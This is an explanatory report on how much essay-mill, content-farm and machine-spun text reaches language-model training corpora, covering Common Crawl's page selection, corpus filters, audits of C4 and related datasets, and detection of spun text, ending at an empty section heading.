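# Content farms and essay mills in language model training data: how much is there, how filters treat it, and what it does to models

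## What essay mills and content farms publish, and how it reaches a training corpus

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large filtered body of text taken mostly from public web pages. Some of those pages exist only to bring in customers or advertising money. Essay mills sell written coursework to students. Content farms are sites, or networks of sites, that publish large amounts of cheap text to earn advertising or referral money from search traffic. Both offer free text to attract search visitors, so both practise search-engine optimisation (SEO), writing or arranging pages so that search engines rank them higher.

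These pages are public, so the crawlers that gather text for language models can collect them. Researchers have studied how many of the pages end up in training corpora much more than they have studied whether the pages change the models.

### Essay mills

An essay mill's customer fills in a form with the topic, length and deadline, and a hired writer produces an essay that only the customer receives. The text that the mill puts on the open web is marketing, in the form of adverts, free sample essays and homework answers.

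The adverts offer the writing service itself, with prices, guarantees and order forms. Medway et al. (2018) covertly approached five essay mills, bought an assignment from two of them, and identified ten cues in the websites' wording that serve to reassure nervous buyers. Adverts also appear on sites the mills do not own. Times Higher Education reported that researchers had found them on universities' web pages. For instance, a student resources page at the University of Western Australia carried a notice for an essay contest with a $1,000 prize, organised by EssayOnTime, a company that charged A$27.11 for a 275-word page.

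Essay mills post free sample essays on popular topics to attract search traffic, according to Wikipedia's article *Essay mill*. Lists of essay topics and guides to essay writing serve the same purpose. A student who searches for psychology research topics may land on a list of a hundred, surrounded by a discount offer, a chat box and a price calculator. Apart from this sales material, a sample essay looks like any other student essay, with continuous prose on an academic subject, an introduction, a conclusion and often a list of references.

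Homework answers are shorter. The page repeats a question from an assignment and either gives a worked answer or shows the first lines and sells the rest. Repeating the question helps the site make money, because the next student with the same assignment will type the same words into a search engine.

These kinds of page need separate treatment because automatic filters mostly classify a page by its words. An advert reads like sales copy, a sample essay like schoolwork, and a homework answer like a reference page, so a filter that removes adverts may well keep sample essays and homework answers.

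### Content farms

A content farm usually makes money by selling advertising space next to its articles, or by earning a referral fee when a reader follows a link to a shop and buys something. Readers often cannot tell that such a fee exists. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks publishers to disclose these "affiliate" links and explain them. *An Empirical Study of Affiliate Marketing Disclosures on YouTube and Pinterest* (2018) found the kind of explanation the FTC recommends in only 1.82% of affiliate content on YouTube and 2.43% on Pinterest. If text sites are similar to these video and picture platforms, many paid recommendations in web text are not marked as paid.

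The business works only if an article costs less than it will earn. The best-documented example is Demand Media, the American owner of the how-to site eHow, which had to describe its methods to investors after it went public in January 2011. Its annual report for 2011, the *Form 10-K*, explains how it chose and produced articles. Software analysed search queries to find topics that people were looking up and that advertisers would pay to appear beside. The company predicted the return on each article and aimed to commission only those above a minimum. Freelance writers claimed titles from an online list, editors checked their work, and more software matched adverts to the finished page. CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy*, citing the company's filing, reports that the freelancers produced more than 5,700 articles and videos a day in the second quarter of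 2010. By early 2012 eHow held over 3 million text articles. Google sent many of the readers, and its advertising and content arrangements with Demand Media brought in 33% of the company's revenue in 2011.

Demand Media called its articles high-quality and pointed to its fact-checking and its plagiarism software. Fortune's *lack of demand for demand media* (2010) said the articles were often terrible and cited the venture capitalist Bo Peabody, who had searched Google for how to roast a chicken and found an "absolutely useless" eHow recipe at the top. A company's praise of its own product and one bad recipe are both weak evidence about the quality of millions of articles.

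On 24 February 2011 Google announced a change to its ranking that noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. In *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011), Google said it aimed to lower the rankings of sites that add little value, copy from others or are "just not very useful". Boulton (2011) pointed out in eWEEK that the announcement did not mention content farms, though the search journalist Danny Sullivan thought that sites such as eHow could well be the target. Demand Media later told investors that Google's changes during 2011 had substantially reduced its visits from search, mainly because eHow's traffic fell from the second quarter.

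The change moved pages down Google's results but left them on the web, where a crawler that chose pages differently could still collect them. Meanwhile, new articles became cheaper to make. Spinning software swaps words and phrases in an existing article so that search engines do not detect the copies, and since 2022 publishers have used language models to write entire sites with little human input.

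### From web page to corpus

A free sample essay on an essay mill's website most likely enters a training corpus through Common Crawl, a small American nonprofit whose free archive of web pages is the main source for most open corpora. Common Crawl reports that its November 2026 crawl alone contains 2.2 billion pages. More than 80% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, came from filtered versions of the archive.

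That last figure appears in Baack's *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024), the main study of how Common Crawl works. Baack, a researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, interviewed Common Crawl's director and its main crawl engineer in 2023 and read the organisation's mailing list, website and technical slides. The archive is a sample of the internet, and links determine most of what goes into it. Both Baack's paper and its companion, the Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), reject the common idea that the archive is a copy of the whole internet.

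Since 2017 Common Crawl has relied almost entirely on a measure called harmonic centrality, which rates a domain (a registered web address such as example.com) by how close it lies to all other domains in the network of links. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the formula:

H(v) = Σ 1/d(v,u), summed over every other domain u

Here d is the number of link steps between the domain v and another domain u. If three domains link directly to the essay mill, and four more reach it through one intermediate domain, the essay mill scores 3 × 1 + 4 × ½ = 5. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a higher score, and takes more pages from it. Common Crawl then adjusts the ranking in favour of pages that are new or that it has not fetched recently, and stops at a monthly quota.

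A page's harmonic centrality score does not depend on its content. Common Crawl's staff prefer the measure to PageRank, Google's original measure, partly because spammers find it harder to inflate with artificial links, but this does little against a content farm that many real sites link to. Common Crawl also gives every page on a domain the same score, so an essay-mill advert on a university's website gets the university's score. A link in the advert also shortens the path to the essay mill's own site.

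Common Crawl deliberately leaves it to users to judge content. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech, for example, needs it to be in the data. Common Crawl makes an exception for spam, because networks of interlinked junk pages can trap a crawler until they fill most of a crawl. Software does not detect these networks reliably, so staff watch for them and intervene by hand. They do this to keep the crawler moving, not to check the quality of pages such as eHow recipes.

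This selection tracks quality poorly. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) compared how fully Common Crawl had fetched each of 5.7 million hosts (roughly, individual websites) with the share of the host's fetched pages that passed a quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ostendorff also simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages and visited hosts in order of harmonic centrality. Depending on the filter, it collected between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as a crawler that visited hosts at random. Link ranking is therefore no substitute for filtering, but the result does not show that Common Crawl favours bad writing, because "quality" here means a program's estimate of how useful a page is for training.

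SEO practitioners have begun to target Common Crawl directly. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) describes a free tool that lets site owners look up the harmonic centrality of about 18 million domains and track it over time. Burns works for the Common Crawl Foundation, which published its own guide for the same readers in June 2026. "If you are not in the crawl, you are not in the model," Burns wrote in *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit*. The reasoning is that better links bring more crawling, and that more crawling gives a site a larger place in the training data. The first step follows from how the crawler works, but a site's place in the training data also depends on the filters.

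Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026) point out in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that no later filter can recover a page the crawler never fetched. If the crawler does fetch the sample essay, the makers of a corpus typically put it through the following steps, though the order varies.

1. Text extraction takes the essay out of the page's code and tries to leave menus and other furniture behind.
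2. Language identification decides that the text is English and sends it to the English part of the corpus.
3. Heuristic filters apply fixed rules about surface features such as length, repetition or punctuation. One such rule keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark.
4. Deduplication removes pages that are identical or nearly identical to others, for example when several essay mills post the same sample.
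5. A quality classifier, a small trained model, scores the page, and the corpus makers drop it if the score falls below their threshold. What the classifier rewards depends on the examples its makers trained it on.

Whatever remains is the training corpus. C4, FineWeb and Dolma are well-known open ones, all built from Common Crawl.

### From corpus to assistant

Developers use the corpus in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word slightly more probable. If the sample essay is in the corpus, the model trains on it too. Pretraining produces a base model, which writes a plausible continuation of any text it receives. Given an exam question, it may write an answer or a second exam question.

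Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on people's preferences between answers or on other rewards. Crawled pages enter mainly through pretraining. A habit in the finished assistant could therefore come from the web or from post-training, and observing the assistant alone is not enough to tell which.

Accuracy, honesty and sycophancy are easy to confuse. Accuracy is whether a model's statements are true. A model that says the Treaty of Versailles was signed in 1920 is inaccurate, because it was signed in 1919. Honesty is whether a model states what it otherwise represents as true. A model is dishonest if it answers a plain question by explaining that a herbal pill has no proven effect, but assures a customer that the pill works when acting as a shop's sales assistant. The model with the wrong date is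 inaccurate but not dishonest, provided it gives the same date whoever asks. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of a correct or candid answer. For example, a sycophantic model might praise a weak essay because the user wrote it, but list the same essay's faults when the user attributes it to a stranger.

A model trained on careless articles could become less accurate by learning their errors. Showing that such articles could also make it dishonest or prone to flattery takes a longer argument.

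### Counting the pages

Attempts to measure junk on the web are much older than language models. *Detecting Spam Web Pages Through Content Analysis*, a 2006 Microsoft study by Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, used a collection of 17,168 judged pages, of which 2,364 (13.8%) were spam. Its automatic rules caught 2,037 of the spam pages and wrongly flagged about 200 legitimate ones. The study defined web spam as artificial pages injected into the web to influence search results or drive traffic. Many essay-mill pages would fit that definition, but an eHow article by a paid freelancer might not. The 13.8% is therefore a rough historical baseline for junk in general and doesn't estimate how much came from essay mills or content farms.

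It is also a share of pages, but prevalence can be measured as a share of sites or words too. The three can differ widely. For example, in a hypothetical collection of 100 sites, ten are content farms with 1,000 short pages each, and the other ninety have 100 longer pages each.

| Unit | Content farms | Other sites | Content farms' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Pages | 10,000 | 9,000 | 53% |
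| Words (300 per farm page, 1,000 per other page) | 3 million | 9 million | 25% |

All three percentages are correct. The share of words comes closest to what a model trains on, because models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Studies more often count sites or pages, which are easier to classify, but converting between these figures requires knowing how many pages each kind of site has and how long they are. Averages are little help here. The February 2026 crawl held 2.1 billion pages from 37.1 million registered domains, about 57 pages per domain, but Common Crawl cautions that a domain's page count only partly reflects its importance, because the crawler obeys sites' restrictions and tries not to overload their servers.

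The content farms' share also depends on whether pages are counted before or after filtering. If a filter removes half of the other sites' pages in the invented collection and keeps all of the farms' pages, the farms' share rises from 53% to 69%.

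## Essay-selling sites in two audits of English web text

In *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (2020), Bahri, Metzler and colleagues at Google scored the language quality of 500 million English pages sampled at random from Common Crawl, and found essay mills among the worst. Other researchers have audited C4, a finished training corpus, by adding up how much text came from each website. Neither group set out to count essay mills, but the Google study gives evidence of how badly some of their pages are written, and the C4 audits provide most of what a count would need.

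### A detector of machine text as a test of bad writing

Bahri and colleagues needed a program to judge 500 million pages, too many for people to read. Training such a program usually takes a large set of pages that people have already marked as good or bad. To avoid that work, they reused a detector that OpenAI had released in 2019 along with its language model GPT-2. The detector was built to estimate the probability that a machine wrote a given passage. OpenAI had further trained an existing language model, RoBERTa, on GPT-2's output until it could tell that output from human text. When Bahri and colleagues tested the detector on an even mix of human and GPT-2 passages, it classified 85% of them correctly.

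The detector also works as a measure of language quality because GPT-2 wrote badly. Its sentences often followed from the last few words but wandered off the subject or contradicted what came earlier. A program trained to separate such text from human writing therefore learns to detect incoherence, whatever the cause. One low-quality page in the paper interrupts a story about an emperor's army with search phrases such as "how to lose weight by swimming laps". The detector gives a page like this a high probability of machine authorship even if GPT-2 did not write it. A detector for current models would be much less likely to work as a measure of quality, because those models write fluently.

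Bahri and colleagues tested the idea on 105 long pages: 35 from the half per cent with the lowest probability of machine authorship, 35 from the middle and 35 from the half per cent with the highest. Two people rated each page 0 if it was incomprehensible or illogical, 1 if it was comprehensible but poorly written, and 2 if it was reasonably well written. The detector's grouping correlated with the average human rating at 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.82), where 1 would be perfect agreement. An ordinary spam classifier reached 0.45 on the same pages (0.31 to 0.58), and the two intervals do not overlap. A second detector, which measures how predictable each word is to GPT-2, reached 0.71 on its own set of pages, so the result does not depend on a single detector.

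The design probably makes the detector look better than it would on everyday pages, because very good and very bad pages are easier to tell apart than pages picked at random. The spam classifier was also a weak baseline, since it had learned from emails rather than web pages. Every page in the check had at least 7,500 characters, while low-quality pages were most common at around 3,000. The check supports using the detector to find clusters of very bad pages, which is how the essay mills were found, but it is weaker evidence that the detector can rank two mediocre pages.

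### Essay mills among the lowest scores

Bahri and colleagues sorted the pages by topic with Google's classification software and compared their quality scores. Pages about law, government and science scored fairly well, while a large fraction of adult pages scored badly. Books and Literature pages also tended to score low, which surprised the researchers, who expected good prose there. They found many essay mills in that category, which they called "essay farms" and suspected of selling "possibly autogenerated" essays.

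Word counts supported the same conclusion. The researchers listed the most frequent terms on pages in different score ranges, and "essay", "writing" and "thesis" appeared in the list for pages that the detector rated as almost certainly machine-written. They had excluded pornographic pages from these lists, which made other kinds of junk easier to see.

They also inspected pages from the top 0.01% of scores, a group of about 50,000, by hand. There they found four main kinds of page:

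- text that seemed to have gone through machine translation into another language and back
- essay mills selling writing services
- pages stuffed with keywords for search engines
- pornographic pages, many with long hidden passages of nonsense

Finally, they plotted the scores of pages on a set of essay-service domains and found that low-quality pages were more common there than on the rest of the web. This is the study's most direct evidence, because it starts from known essay sellers instead of from low-quality pages. But the paper's text does not name the domains or explain how the researchers chose them, so another team could not repeat the comparison.

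Bahri and colleagues thought that software, though not necessarily a neural language model, might have produced some of the low-quality pages on essay-selling sites. Spinning software is one candidate, and a spun advert for an essay service later appeared in data for training assistants. The researchers also noticed a burst of low-quality pages at the start of 2019 and suggested that text generators had improved by then. However, the burst covers every kind of low-quality page, so it is not evidence that essay mills in particular had changed their methods.

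The study does not estimate what share of the web essay mills make up. They were common enough to stand out within one topic and among the roughly 50,000 worst pages, but both are small parts of the sample. A kind of page could fill a tenth of that worst group and still total only 5,000 pages in 500 million, or 0.001%. It could also be far more common if most of its pages scored well.

Many essay-mill pages probably score well, because the detector reacts to garbled language and a competent sample essay is not garbled. If an essay mill's site had 20 spun adverts and 80 sample essays by capable writers, the detector would flag the adverts but pass most of the essays, which would hold most of the site's words. Content farms raise the same difficulty. Strings of keywords got very poor scores, but an eHow article by a paid freelancer normally has readable sentences, even if its advice is thin.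 The classifiers that corpus makers use today rely on different features, and may treat a fluent essay as good educational text.

Bahri and colleagues also used pages that had not yet been filtered for training. Their sample is therefore closer to what the crawler collects than to what a model is trained on, and the difference can be large.

### C4 by website

Google filtered Common Crawl's April 2019 crawl to make C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, and trained its T5 model on it. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues recreated C4 and compared it with the unfiltered English pages from the same crawl. The filters had kept 365 million of 1.1 billion pages, about a third, and 156 billion of 1.4 trillion tokens, about a ninth.

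The filters are mostly heuristic. They drop lines without a final punctuation mark, lines with fewer than three words, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages containing a word from a list of obscenities. None of these rules depends on a page's purpose. They would remove most lines from an essay mill's price table and order form. They would usually keep a sample essay in full paragraphs, as well as a nonsensical spun advert written in punctuated sentences.

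Dodge and colleagues counted C4's tokens by top-level domain (the last part of a web address, such as .com or .gov) and by website, and published the 25 largest of each. No essay mill appears among the 25 websites, where Google's patent search comes first, followed by Wikipedia and several newspapers. However, an essay mill would have to be enormous to make that list. The count by top-level domain cannot reveal essay mills because it combines all .com sites into one total.

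The researchers also looked for machine-generated text, but only on the patent site and not on smaller commercial sites, where spun adverts would be. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so much of that text is probably machine translation.

An essay mill's absence from the top 25 means very little, because C4's text is spread over millions of websites. In Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart*, Washington Post journalists Chen and Schaul say they had planned to classify the 1,000 largest domains by hand, but found that these held only 8% of the tokens. They went back to the Allen Institute for AI, which had recreated C4, and obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains.

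The Washington Post (2023) merged the mobile and foreign-language versions of each site, which left 15.1 million domains. Similarweb, a web analytics company, supplied categories for about 10 million of them. Business and industrial sites accounted for 16% of the categorised tokens, technology sites for 15%, and more than half a million personal blogs for 3.8%. An essay mill might be classed as a business or an education site, and the totals for either category would not distinguish it from thousands of legitimate sites. Similarweb's finer subcategories might have separated essay mills out, but the Post combined many of the smallest subcategories.

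Another problem is that a third of the domains have no category, and most of those were offline by 2023, four years after the crawl. If essay mills and content farms close or change their names more often than other sites, they are overrepresented in that third. A possible example is a group of at least ten dumpster-selling sites that the Post reported in the corpus, which had also gone offline. One of them, dumpsteroid.com, ranked 183rd by tokens, close to large online communities. A dumpster seller probably doesn't need that much text to serve its customers, so attracting search traffic is a plausible reason for it, but the Post did not investigate how the text was produced.

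The most useful part of the project was a public search tool that showed a domain's rank, number of tokens and share of C4. Two published lookups give a sense of scale. Willison (2023), in *Inside the secret list of websites that make AI chatbots sound smart*, looked up his own blog, and Tietze (2023), in *Website Rank in Common Crawl's C4 AI Dataset*, looked up three of his own sites and the Post's.

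| Website | Rank in C4 | Tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| washingtonpost.com | 11 | 55 million | 0.04% |
| forum.zettelkasten.de (a discussion forum) | 106,350 | 190,000 | 0.0001% |
| simonwillison.net (a personal blog) | 106,649 | 189,767 | 0.0001% |
| christiantietze.de (a personal site) | 328,137 | 71,000 | 0.00005% |
| zettelkasten.de | 718,385 | 32,000 | 0.00002% |

Willison's blog is a tiny part of C4 but larger than more than 99% of the sites in it. Outside the top 1,000 domains, the average site has about 9,500 tokens. An essay mill with a few hundred sample essays could therefore rank quite high and still be absent from any published list. Nobody has published the number of essay mills in C4, but if there were, for illustration, 1,000 of them, each as large as Willison's blog, they would together hold 190 million tokens, or 0.12% of the corpus. That is about three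 and a half times as much text as the Washington Post's own site contributed.

### Three corpora by type of site

A year after the Post's article, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, had people visit and label the websites behind C4 and two other corpora, RefinedWeb and Dolma. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) mainly studied whether the sites allowed AI companies to use their text, and as part of that work they recorded what each site was for.

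They labelled two groups of sites, and a site could have more than one label. The first group combined the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, a total of 3,950 after removing duplicates. The second was a random 2,000 from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three corpora. They used these labels to estimate how each corpus divides between types of site. In C4, they estimated that 48.5% of the tokens came from the websites of organisations and individuals, 23.2% from blogs and 20% from e-commerce sites.

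The labelling guide had no label for essay mills. A site that sells essays could count as e-commerce or as a company website, and a content farm as a blog, a news site or an encyclopedia. The guide included a question about promoting illegal activities, but the answers would not identify essay mills reliably because the law on them differs between countries.

The free-text notes are more promising. Under the guide, labellers were to describe each site in a short phrase, as precise as possible, such as "Informal blog site for baking recipes". For an essay mill, a labeller would presumably have written something like "essay-writing service". Longpre and colleagues released their annotations, so anyone can search the notes for such phrases.

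Even a careful search would give only a rough answer, because 2,000 random sites are too few to measure a rare kind of site precisely. If one domain in 1,000 were an essay mill, a sample of this size would contain two on average, and none about one time in seven. The share of tokens would be harder to estimate, since a few large sites can hold most of the text. Even for e-commerce, a common category, the estimate has a margin of error of 17.8 percentage points either way. Longpre and colleagues also acknowledge that the random sample may overrepresent better-known or better sites, because it includes only domains found in all three corpora.

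In the audit, sites with third-party advertising held an estimated 23.5% of C4's tokens, with a margin of error of 12.6 points. This is a loose upper bound on the share from content farms that depend on such advertising, because it also includes newspapers and hobby sites that carry adverts. It may exclude farms that earn only referral fees.

The findings on permission also bear on essay mills, although Longpre and colleagues do not discuss them. Websites use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Among the largest domains, news sites with nearly 45% of all news tokens had fully blocked at least one AI-related crawler by April 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. The researchers expect crawls that respect these files to shift from news and forums towards the sites of organisations and shops. Essay mills need strangers to find their pages, so they have little reason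 to block crawlers. If they remain in crawls that lose news sites, their share of the text will grow, and a count in C4, which dates from 2019, might therefore be too low for a corpus made today.

### The nearest published counts

No one appears to have published token counts for named essay mills or homework-answer sites in C4, FineWeb or Dolma, although the Post's search tool could return the count for any one domain in C4.

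Common Crawl's list of the 500 domains with the most pages in its December 2025 crawl includes no essay mills. Chegg, which sells homework help by subscription, and Course Hero, where students share study material, are not on it either. The smallest domains listed have about 78,000 pages each, so each essay mill had fewer than that, or less than 0.004% of the crawl. The question-and-answer site answers.com is on the list, with 95,571 pages.

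Much higher shares appear in *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, results that a developer posted on Weights & Biases, a platform for machine-learning projects. The developer scored web pages for how useful they would be for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, and kept the top tenth. In the science part, Chegg had 40,781 of 29.4 million pages (0.14%), making it the 15th-largest of nearly 2 million domains. In the humanities part, the study-guide site eNotes ranked seventh with 108,256 of 28.3 million pages (0.38%), ahead of *The Economist*.

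Neither percentage can be applied to C4, FineWeb or Dolma, because both count pages instead of tokens and the post does not name the corpus behind them. Choosing pages that help with exam questions also selects for sites full of exam questions. The results still suggest that homework sites can take up more of a corpus after filtering than before, if the filter favours text that resembles schoolwork.

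### How to count essay-mill text

Anyone with a list of essay mills could make the missing count, because the makers of most open corpora store the web address, or URL, of each page next to its text. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, used that field to total the documents and tokens from every domain in C4, RedPajama and other corpora. The same calculation with a list of essay mills gives their share:

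share = tokens on pages from the listed domains ÷ all tokens in the corpus

In practice the work has four steps.

1. Compile a list of domains that belonged to essay mills when the crawl took place. For C4 that means April 2019.
2. Reduce each URL in the corpus to its registered domain, so that blog.example.com and www.example.com both count as example.com.
3. Select the pages whose domain is on the list and add up their tokens.
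4. Read a random sample of the selected pages and sort them into adverts, sample essays, homework answers and anything else.

The third step is easiest when the corpus already includes token counts. Each row of Hugging Face's *fineweb edu*, the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational, contains a page's URL, token count and quality score. For example, one page from achieve.org has 341 tokens and a score of about 2.7. A short database query could find the total token count and average score for essay-mill pages. For C4, the researcher would have to count the tokens from the text.

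Counting pages takes less computing because it needs only the URLs. Hagar's collection *LLM-training-URLs* (2024) has the URLs of 365 million pages in C4, 968 million in RefinedWeb and 7.18 billion in CulturaX, a multilingual corpus. The C4 list, *c4 en urls*, contains only the corpus name and the URLs, so it can't be used to measure page length.

Hagar and Bandy (2025), in *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl*, combine these lists with page counts for each domain in 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which makes it possible to compare an essay mill's page count before and after filtering. For example, if the April 2019 crawl had held 10,000 English pages from one essay mill and C4 had kept 6,000 of them, the filters would have kept that site's pages at nearly twice the overall rate, which was about a third of English pages.

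Compiling the list of domains is harder than the arithmetic, because one company may trade under many names and a domain that sold essays in 2019 may have a different owner now. A count by domain gives a minimum, since it leaves out text that essay mills place on other people's sites. For example, the EssayOnTime notice on the University of Western Australia's website would count as university text.

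Searching the text itself can find some of what the list misses. Dodge and colleagues kept a searchable copy of C4 online until the end of 2021, and the Post's journalists used a similar tool from the Allen Institute to find 72,000 mentions of "swastika". A search for phrases from essay mills' order pages would find adverts on any website, but also university warnings that quote the same phrases, so someone would have to read a sample of the matches to tell them apart.

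## Articles rewritten by spinning software

Spinning programs, or spinners, swap words in an article to make copies that fool search engines. A search for fixed phrases misses these copies, and they can also get past deduplication when someone builds a training corpus. At least one text about an essay service, almost certainly spun, has reached a dataset for training AI assistants.

### How a spinner works

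Zhang, Wang and Voelker (2014), in *DSpin*, took apart The Best Spinner, a $77 program that spammers on SEO forums regarded as the standard tool. Its core is a synonym dictionary, which in August 2013 had 92,386 entries and about 750,000 synonyms. The program looks up the words and phrases of an article and turns some of them into slots, each with a list of alternatives. The user chooses how many, from every word to one in four. An essay seller's sentence with three slots could look like this:

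> Our writers deliver {cheap|affordable|inexpensive|low-cost} essays on any {subject|topic|theme|area} before your next {class|lesson|lecture|seminar}.

For each copy, the spinner picks one option per slot. Three slots with four options each give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions of the sentence, and ten such slots give more than a million. The result often reads badly because a synonym that fits one sentence may not fit another.

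Most spun articles are made to carry links. A spammer takes an article from an online directory, often on an unrelated subject, and spins it. Other software then posts the versions on hundreds of other people's sites, each with a link to the site the spammer wants to promote. One seller offered to spin and post 500 articles for $5. The links are meant to raise the promoted site's search ranking, and they could also raise its harmonic centrality, the link measure Common Crawl uses to choose what to fetch.

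The simplest kind of deduplication cannot detect reworded text. *CCNet* (2019), a set of programs for extracting text from Common Crawl, finds repeated paragraphs by comparing their hashes, short codes computed from the wording. Swapping a single word changes the code, so the reworded paragraph no longer matches the original.

A more tolerant method compares shingles, which are overlapping runs of, for example, four words. Two pages count as near-duplicates if they share enough of them. But consider two versions of the sentence above:

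- Our writers deliver **cheap** essays on any **subject** before your next **class**
- Our writers deliver **affordable** essays on any **topic** before your next **lesson**

Nine of the twelve words are the same, but every run of four words includes a changed one, so the two sentences share no four-word shingles. For this reason, the manual for The Best Spinner recommended changing at least one word in four.

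Real copies keep some shingles because the program can't replace every word it targets. Zhang and colleagues spun a 482-word article about mobile advertising at 16 different settings. On average, the versions shared between 21% and 61% of their shingles, depending on the setting, while unrelated articles shared 20%. Shingle overlap therefore barely distinguished copies spun at the heaviest settings from unrelated articles. A corpus maker who removed only pages that shared at least 75% of their shingles, for instance, would keep the average copy at every setting.

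### Comparing the words a spinner leaves alone

Zhang and colleagues' solution was to concentrate on the words that the spinner cannot change. They obtained The Best Spinner's dictionary and separated the words on each page that appear in it from those that do not. Words missing from the dictionary make up only about 6% of a page on average, but they stay the same in every copy. DSpin, the researchers' detection program, compares two pages like this:

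similarity = unchangeable words on both pages ÷ unchangeable words on either page

If two pages have 20 such words each and share 18 of them, the similarity is 18 ÷ 22, or 82%. DSpin treats pairs above 75% as probably spun from the same article. It then compares the remaining words, counting synonyms as matches, to remove false positives.

The method worked well in tests. Spun copies of the mobile advertising article scored between 75% and 98%, while unrelated articles scored 28%. The researchers then spun 30 other articles 20 times each, and DSpin matched all 600 copies to the right source. They also read 396 pages from the live web that DSpin had grouped and found no unrelated pages in the same group, although some pairs were near-copies with a new title or footer. But DSpin had the same dictionary as the program that made the test articles. A spinner with a different dictionary would change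 different words, and the researchers could not tell how many such pages DSpin missed on the web.

Zhang and colleagues used DSpin on two collections. For the first, they paid a seller on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, to create links, and followed the links to 797 wikis that spammers were using. They collected new pages from these wikis throughout December 2012. After they removed exact duplicates and pages without enough English text, 427,881 pages remained, and DSpin identified 225,070 of them, just over half, as spun. With exact duplicates included, the share was 35.6%. The second collection was about a million articles from GoArticles, a public directory that tried to keep spam out, and about 7% of those were spun.

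Neither figure estimates how much of the web is spun. The researchers chose the wikis because spammers had already found them, and chose GoArticles partly because spammers discussed it on their forums. The collections are more than five years older than the crawl behind C4, but they show how widely spun text spreads across other people's sites, where a count by essay-mill domain would miss it. Copies of an article appeared on 12 wikis on average, and on 228 in one case.

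### Spun text and plagiarism software

Students also use spinners, to disguise copied work. In *Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2022) tested whether two plagiarism checkers, Turnitin and PlagScan, could detect spun text. They assembled documents from paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, research preprints and student theses. They submitted some unaltered and the rest after rewriting them with one of two commercial spinners, SpinBot or SpinnerChief. The table gives the average percentage of text that each checker reported as matching a source.

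| Version of the text | Turnitin, Wikipedia | Turnitin, preprints | PlagScan, Wikipedia | PlagScan, preprints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.7 | 84.0 | 65.0 | 44.6 |
| SpinnerChief, aiming at every fourth word | 74.5 | 58.5 | 19.1 | 9.2 |
| SpinnerChief, aiming at every second word | 50.1 | 38.8 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| SpinBot | 30.2 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The theses are left out because Turnitin matched only 5.4% of even the unaltered ones, probably because it had few of them on file. On the other texts, small changes had large effects. SpinnerChief's heavier setting replaced about 19% of the words on average but cut PlagScan's matches on Wikipedia text from 65% to 3%. The test covered only 160 documents, and corpus makers don't use plagiarism checkers. But their programs also depend on finding identical strings of words, so they should have trouble with the same texts.

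Wahle and colleagues also trained classifiers to recognise spun paragraphs without seeing the original. The best of them, built on a language model called Longformer, scored above 99 out of 100 on text from SpinBot, the program that had produced its training examples. It scored between 63 and 76 on text from SpinnerChief's lighter setting, which was not in its training data. The classifier had apparently learned patterns specific to SpinBot rather than the general signs of spinning. People did not do much better in a quiz where the spun excerpts came from SpinnerChief. The 32 volunteers, all from the academic integrity community, judged 66% of excerpts correctly, and guessing would have got about half right.

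### Tortured phrases in journals

Spinners do the most obvious damage to technical terms, because a term such as "random forest" (a machine-learning method) loses its meaning when a program replaces its words one by one. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) collects examples from published research papers, in which "artificial intelligence" became "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" became "flag to clamor", and the "naïve Bayes" classifier became "innocent Bayes".

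The three researchers searched the literature for 30 such phrases and found the most matches in one journal, Elsevier's *Microprocessors and Microsystems*. They then ran OpenAI's GPT-2 detector on 389 abstracts that the journal had accepted within 30 days. Bahri and colleagues had used the same kind of program to find badly written web pages. On a scale where 1 means certainly machine-written, 81% of the abstracts scored at least 0.9, compared with only 3% of about 139,000 other Elsevier abstracts from 2021. But 36% of a small set of Chinese abstracts that Google had translated into English also scored that high. A high score is therefore evidence of some kind of machine processing, but not necessarily spinning.

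Cabanac and colleagues suspected that rewriting tools produced the tortured phrases but could not rule out translation software or text generators. Later work makes spinners the more likely source. In *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature*, Martel, Lentschat and Labbé (2024) took tortured phrases that researchers had already found in journals and searched for them in Wahle and colleagues' collection of original paragraphs and versions rewritten by known spinners. They extracted about 2,000 sentences containing the phrases. By October 2023 the Problematic Paper Screener, a website that searches for known tortured phrases, had flagged 11,945 papers.

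These papers had passed journal editing and review, so human checks do not reliably stop spun text either. None of these studies measured how many of the papers are in training corpora.

### An essay-service text in data for assistants

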